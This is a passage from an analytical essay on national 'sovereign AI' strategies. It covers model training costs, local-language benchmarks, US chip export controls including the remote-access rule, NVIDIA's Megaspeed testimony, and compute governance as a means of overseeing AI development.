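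ICTworks blames scale, comparing India's $1.25 billion AI mission and Canada's C$2 billion strategy with the $690 billion that the four largest American cloud companies were expected to invest in 2026. The comparison overstates the problem, because most of those companies' data centres serve customers around the world, and a country does not need to match them to train one model. Training costs are a fairer test. ICTworks puts the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, at more than $100 million, and a single training run for GPT-5 at a reported $500 million. India could pay for such a run, but it would also need researchers, data and money for failed attempts, and would need them again for the next model.

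A smaller model is cheap to train. A consortium led by SK Telecom trained A.X K1, a Korean model with 519 billion parameters, of which it uses 33 billion at a time. According to the CNAS index, the main training run took about 73 days on 1,024 to 1,536 NVIDIA H200 GPUs. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, those 1.8 to 2.7 million GPU-hours would cost $4.5 million to $6.7 million, not counting staff, data or earlier experiments. Huang's "not that hard" and "not that costly" are reasonable descriptions of this kind of project, at least for a country with South Korea's engineers.

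Staying competitive is harder. Aleph Alpha, the German company that promised in 2023 to lead Europe in sovereign AI, failed to keep up, gave up developing large general models and moved into consulting, according to Sacra's *$100B sovereign AI boom*. The Canadian company Cohere has since agreed to take it over.

### Do local models handle local languages better?

HyperCLOVA X, which Naver built with Korean as a priority, scored lower than GPT-4 on a Korean benchmark, though a model trained mainly for one language should beat a general model in that language if local data matters as much as Huang claims. For the benchmark, *KMMLU*, published in 2025, Son and colleagues collected 35,030 multiple-choice questions in 45 subjects from original Korean exams rather than translating an English test. GPT-4 answered 59.95% correctly, HyperCLOVA X 53.40%, and the best open model, trained mainly on English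 and Chinese, 50.54%.

The larger general model scored higher, even on Korean exams. This is evidence against the assumption that a national model will be better at the national language simply because it is national. It is not conclusive, because the models compared are now old and exam questions measure knowledge better than they measure tone or cultural judgement.

Adapting an existing model has a better record. In 2025 the Indian company Sarvam took Mistral Small, a French open-weight model with 24 billion parameters, and trained it further for Indian languages. In its own tests, Sarvam reported an average improvement of about 20% over the original on Indian-language benchmarks. This result shows the value of local data, not of building a model from scratch.

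Switzerland has the most encouraging example of a model built from scratch. The canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus, a Swiss public model, to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that it outperforms Llama Scout, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, at this task. CNAS gives no scores and does not say whether Llama received the same fine-tuning. If it did not, the difference may come from Ticino's data rather than from Apertus itself.

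General models are weakest in languages with little text online, so local data helps most there. These languages also have the least material for training a model from scratch. Especially for them, Huang's argument about culture supports collecting local data and adapting someone else's model, which is close to what he was recommending by 2026.

### The alternatives

**Renting** is the quickest option. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that for countries behind the frontier, adopting AI rapidly can matter more than sovereignty. Renting also leaves the risk of falling prices with the owner of the chips. Martindale reports that GPU rental prices in Asia fell in 2026 after an American crackdown on smuggling to China, which helped tenants but hurt anyone who had just bought a data centre. Tenants give up assured access, and also legal control if the provider is American.

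Some arrangements recover part of that control. In France, S3NS, which is majority-owned by the defence company Thales, runs Google's cloud technology, and the French-owned Bleu runs Microsoft's. Both aim to keep data under European law, though they still need American software. The most secure version, which governments use mainly for defence and intelligence, is a cloud with no connection to the provider's wider network. The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act sets four tiers that require more European ownership as the work becomes more sensitive, according to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying*.

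Pooling computers spreads the cost of owning them. European countries already share supercomputers through the joint programme EuroHPC, and Cape Town's project will serve universities elsewhere in Africa. But the partners give up sole control and have to agree on who goes first. In a crisis they may all want the machines at once, and the host country has the strongest position.

**Adapting open-weight models** saves most of the cost of training. It is already the usual choice for national model projects, and Meta's Llama is the base for 14 of the 25 that disclose their base model. A country that adapts a model has no control over how the original developer trained it and no claim on the next version. The newsletter article *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes the future openness of both Llama and Alibaba's Qwen as uncertain, so this could matter soon. But neither company can take back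 a copy that a government has already downloaded. Governments are also producing alternatives. Of the 50 national language models that the article counts, 43 have open weights or are due to get them.

Adaptation still requires skilled people and hardware. In a survey by the Linux Foundation (2025), which promotes open-source software, 35% of respondents named a shortage of technical expertise as a top obstacle to adopting open-source AI. But the hardware can be modest. A country could adapt an open-weight model, run it on a small domestic or shared system for tax records and medical files, and rent capacity for everything else. NVIDIA would still sell chips for this, but fewer to each government.

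## What does it mean for export controls and for governing AI through compute?

Huang tells every country to own AI infrastructure, but the American government decides which countries may buy the chips for it. Its current rules often give American-owned data centres easier access to chips than locally owned ones, which works against national ownership. The chip supply also matters for limiting dangerous AI development, because a government that controls the chips can control who trains the largest models. As more countries build their own data centres, such limits would need the cooperation of more governments, though nearly all of those governments still depend on chips that Washington can withhold.

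### The AI Diffusion Rule

American controls on AI chips date from October 2022 and at first concentrated on China. In January 2025, President Biden's last month in office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, extended them to the whole world with the AI Diffusion Rule. A fact sheet, the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), said it was essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails". The rule sorted countries into three groups, which a law firm's summary, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, sets out:

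- Eighteen close allies and partners, among them Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, could buy chips with few limits.
- Countries under an American arms embargo, including China, remained almost entirely cut off.
- Every other country faced a cap. The default was the equivalent of about 50,000 advanced GPUs through 2027. A government could double that by signing an agreement with Washington, and data-centre operators that met American security standards could apply for larger allowances.

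The caps would have obstructed much of what Huang recommended. The capped group included India, Malaysia, Singapore and Vietnam, whose leaders he had met before his Dubai speech, as well as the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The full 1 GW planned for Stargate UAE would power about 320,000 GPUs, more than six times the default cap, assuming the 3.1 kilowatts per GPU that Humain's plans imply.

NVIDIA called the rule "misguided". In a statement quoted in heise online's *New export restrictions*, the company complained that officials had drafted more than 200 pages in secret, that the rule would impose bureaucratic control over how American companies design and market their products, and that it was an attempt to "rig market outcomes". NVIDIA had a commercial reason to object, since it stood to lose sales in most of the world. But American partners and allies also protested, according to Morrison Foerster's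 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's analysis.

The Trump administration never enforced the rule, so countries escaped its caps. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports that BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would withdraw the rule. On the same day, BIS warned that using certain Ascend chips made by the Chinese company Huawei, one of the few alternatives to American suppliers, could violate American export controls.

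President Trump then made the spread of American AI a policy goal. His July 2025 executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, set up a programme in which groups of companies propose complete packages, from chips to models and applications, and the government helps sell them abroad. This suits NVIDIA and is consistent with Huang's view that other countries need infrastructure. It fits less well with his advice about models, because a country that buys the whole package gets American models.

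### The rules in December 2026

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now looks at who owns a chip buyer as well as where the buyer is. In May 2026, as Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) explain on a law firm's blog, BIS clarified that a company with a Chinese headquarters or parent needs a licence for advanced chips even if it operates outside China. BIS had relaxed its policy on China itself in January. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved NVIDIA's H200, an older chip, and its equivalents from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. One condition is that shipments to China not exceed half of those to American customers.

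Export controls did not generally stop a data centre in a third country from renting chips to a Chinese company that could not import them. BIS had held since 2009 that supplying computing power over a network is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, narrows that gap. A seller needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that supplies significant compute to companies from China or another arms-embargoed country. If a data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator needs the licence. Owners and operators already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get one. The rule exempts commercial recommender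 systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 of them. SK Telecom's consortium trained its Korean model on 1,024 to 1,536 H200s in 73 days, and 760 could do the same training in three to five months. The rule will keep Chinese companies from renting enough chips to train a frontier model, but it allows them enough for a respectable smaller one.

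The same rule requires a licence for shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where BIS sees a high risk that controlled chips will be diverted to buyers or countries not allowed to have them. American companies are exempt if the exporter files reports. Microsoft could therefore fill a data centre in Malaysia without a licence while a Malaysian company would need one, which is the reverse of what Huang's advice would call for.

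| Buyer or destination | Main rule in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| China | Licence required; case-by-case review for the H200 and weaker chips |
| Companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent, anywhere | Licence required |
| Data centres supplying significant compute to Chinese companies, anywhere | Licence required |
| Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand | Licence required, except for American companies |
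| UAE | No licence for government agencies, two Emirati companies and eight American ones; licence required for others |
| Close allies such as France, Britain and South Korea | No licence for ordinary purchases |

These rules may change again. BIS is taking comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027, and the law firm Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's statements about whether earlier data-centre deals were legal are open to dispute.

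### Megaspeed and Huang's testimony

American authorities have been investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based NVIDIA customer, diverted chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 over national security concerns about a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. He returned as chief executive on 23 November and answered questions about Megaspeed in Congress the following week.

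For years, Huang said he was certain that nobody was smuggling or diverting NVIDIA's chips to China and that China was not using American chips to train its weapons, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips*. On 1 December, House members questioned him behind closed doors for more than 11 hours. He mostly replied that he did not know or could not recall, CBS News reports. Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, reports that he admitted some chips had ended up in China, and sums up his defence as NVIDIA not having known.

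Two days later he publicly told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed, with regret, that smugglers were taking computers containing NVIDIA's chips into China. In his account of Megaspeed, reported in NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), he learned of the government's investigation in 2024. NVIDIA later found that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centres, and in June 2025 it put the company on a "no-sell" list.

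Huang said NVIDIA follows export rules but cannot control how its chips move through the supply chain. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows that Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of lying to the public and to investors. *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* (Bell, 2026) quotes his defence: "I made statements that were truthful." Gioino reports that a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to NVIDIA, which could help settle what the company knew.

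Whatever the investigation finds, Huang's account of Megaspeed is a problem for his advice to governments. If every country follows that advice, there will be many more foreign data centres full of NVIDIA chips, and according to his testimony, the company could not fully inspect even a customer already under investigation.

### NVIDIA's new checks and its order of priority

On 30 November, the day before the House session, NVIDIA announced a larger compliance programme. It will require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs so far, fewer than half the number NVIDIA has promised South Korea alone. It works better against diversion than against remote access, because a forbidden customer can use a chip from abroad while the chip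 stays where it should be.

NVIDIA says it is applying the Commerce Department's new remote-access rule worldwide. Press reports also describe a much looser limit, a 49% cap on the share of their business that NVIDIA's cloud partners may do with Chinese customers. If that means computing capacity, a partner with 100,000 H200s could rent 49,000 of them to Chinese companies, about 65 times the number that requires a licence under the federal rule.

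NVIDIA also said it had always supported "first and best access" to leading American chips for customers in the United States and allied countries. This is compatible with the claim that every country should own AI as long as there are enough chips for all. When chips are scarce, non-allied countries have to wait. NVIDIA did not say which countries count as allied. In Dubai, Huang warned governments against relying on others for their intelligence. A government that took the warning seriously would now have to ask how far it can rely on NVIDIA. This is particularly true of Malaysia and Singapore, whose leaders Huang had courted and whose companies now need American licences.

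### Why chips are a point of control

Export controls are one form of compute governance, which means overseeing AI development by tracking, allocating or restricting the chips it needs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard argument for this approach. Chips are physical, so sellers can withhold them and regulators can count them, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide. Large clusters also use enough electricity to be noticeable, and only a few companies can make the most advanced chips.

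Sastry and colleagues say a government could use this control to learn who is able to train very large models, steer chips towards uses it favours, and enforce rules by denying computing power to those who break them. A treaty limiting the size of training runs, for example, would need a way to check that nobody was secretly exceeding the limit.

### More governments, one supplier

National data centres would complicate such a treaty. Inspectors need the host government's permission to enter a site. A government that owns the site has secrets to protect and may be less willing to let them in than a commercial owner would be. According to the census of major cloud providers, only 24 countries had chips suited to training. If Huang persuaded every country to build its own AI, inspectors might have to deal with nearly 200 governments. Some sites, such as the underground ones the UAE is reportedly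 considering, would also be harder to monitor from outside.

Governing AI through compute is less difficult than the numbers alone suggest, though. A treaty covering only the largest training runs could ignore a site as small as Mistral's. The governments that matter most are those with gigawatt campuses, namely the United States, China and perhaps a few in the Gulf. That group will grow if better algorithms let smaller sites train dangerous models. It is also larger if the concern is running or adapting an existing model, which takes far less compute than training one.

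Because the five main national projects depend on American suppliers, Washington can attach conditions to the next shipment of chips for any of them. The November rule extends this power to machines already installed. Under the rule, data centres that keep serving Chinese companies without a licence could face future export restrictions, and governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower standing in the export-control system.

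Export controls give Washington the most leverage before chips are sold. After a sale, Washington can threaten to withhold new chips, but this works only to the extent that the owner needs them and Washington can find out what the data centre is doing.

Frequent use of export controls may weaken US leverage further. In less than two years, Washington imposed worldwide caps, dropped them within four months, reopened part of the Chinese market and then added licences for five countries. Each reversal gives governments a reason to look for another supplier, as South Korea is starting to do with its own chip companies.

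A single point of control also serves the interests of whoever holds it. The United States uses its export rules mainly to keep computing power from China and other rivals, rather than to make AI safer. In July 2026 it eased export controls for the UAE, partly in recognition of support for an American military operation, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). A government could use the same licences to require safety tests or limit training.

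### A Gulf campus on American terms

Stargate UAE is a hard case because the campus is in the UAE but American companies are to run it. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists who can receive advanced chips there without a licence: Emirati government agencies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies, including OpenAI and Oracle. The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. If they have not become American companies by then, they must apply again.

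If Washington and other governments agreed to limit training runs, Washington could order OpenAI and Oracle, which operate the campus, to comply. It would need the authority under US law to do this, but not Emirati consent. International inspectors would need Emirati consent to enter the site. If the UAE rejected the limit, it could seize the campus. The chips would still work, but the Emirati government would have to run them without American engineers or replacement parts, and it is uncertain how long it could do so.

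The answer would be different if G42 ran the campus with its own staff and models, as a strict definition of sovereign AI requires. The US government could then threaten to stop future shipments, but it would have no direct authority over an Emirati operator. Turning G42 into an American company would restore some of that authority but make the campus less sovereign.

G42 can receive chips without a licence, but it would still need one to supply significant compute to Chinese companies. Under the Federal Register text, approval does not override restrictions based on how a buyer will use the chips, and BIS later put its remote access rule among those restrictions.

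On these terms the UAE gains a veto over inspections, and Washington keeps most of its power to stop a training run. That power depends more on who operates the machines than on where they are, and Washington would use it only if it wanted to limit training. If it did not, the UAE could still cut the electricity, which no foreign government can do to a campus in Texas.

### Wider ownership as a safeguard

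Some writers regard such independent power as a benefit. Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argues that restricting powerful AI to a few trusted organisations would concentrate power in their hands. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that a small group with exclusive access to the most capable systems could use them to seize control of a state, and recommends sharing access among several institutions. Sastry and colleagues favour compute governance but list the centralisation of power among its dangers.

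These arguments support spreading access more clearly than they support national ownership. A country whose data centre is too small to train a leading model is a weak counterweight to the companies that can train one. State ownership can also concentrate power at home. The Abu Dhabi campus spreads power among countries, but it also concentrates power within the UAE because the president's brother controls G42.

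In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, describes chips that would keep running only with weekly approval from several international bodies. The approval would cover every chip or none, so nobody could use it to switch off a single rival. Countries could then own their machines and still be bound by a worldwide pause. But NVIDIA and other chipmakers would have to build the mechanism into their products, and the United States would have to share a power it now holds almost alone.
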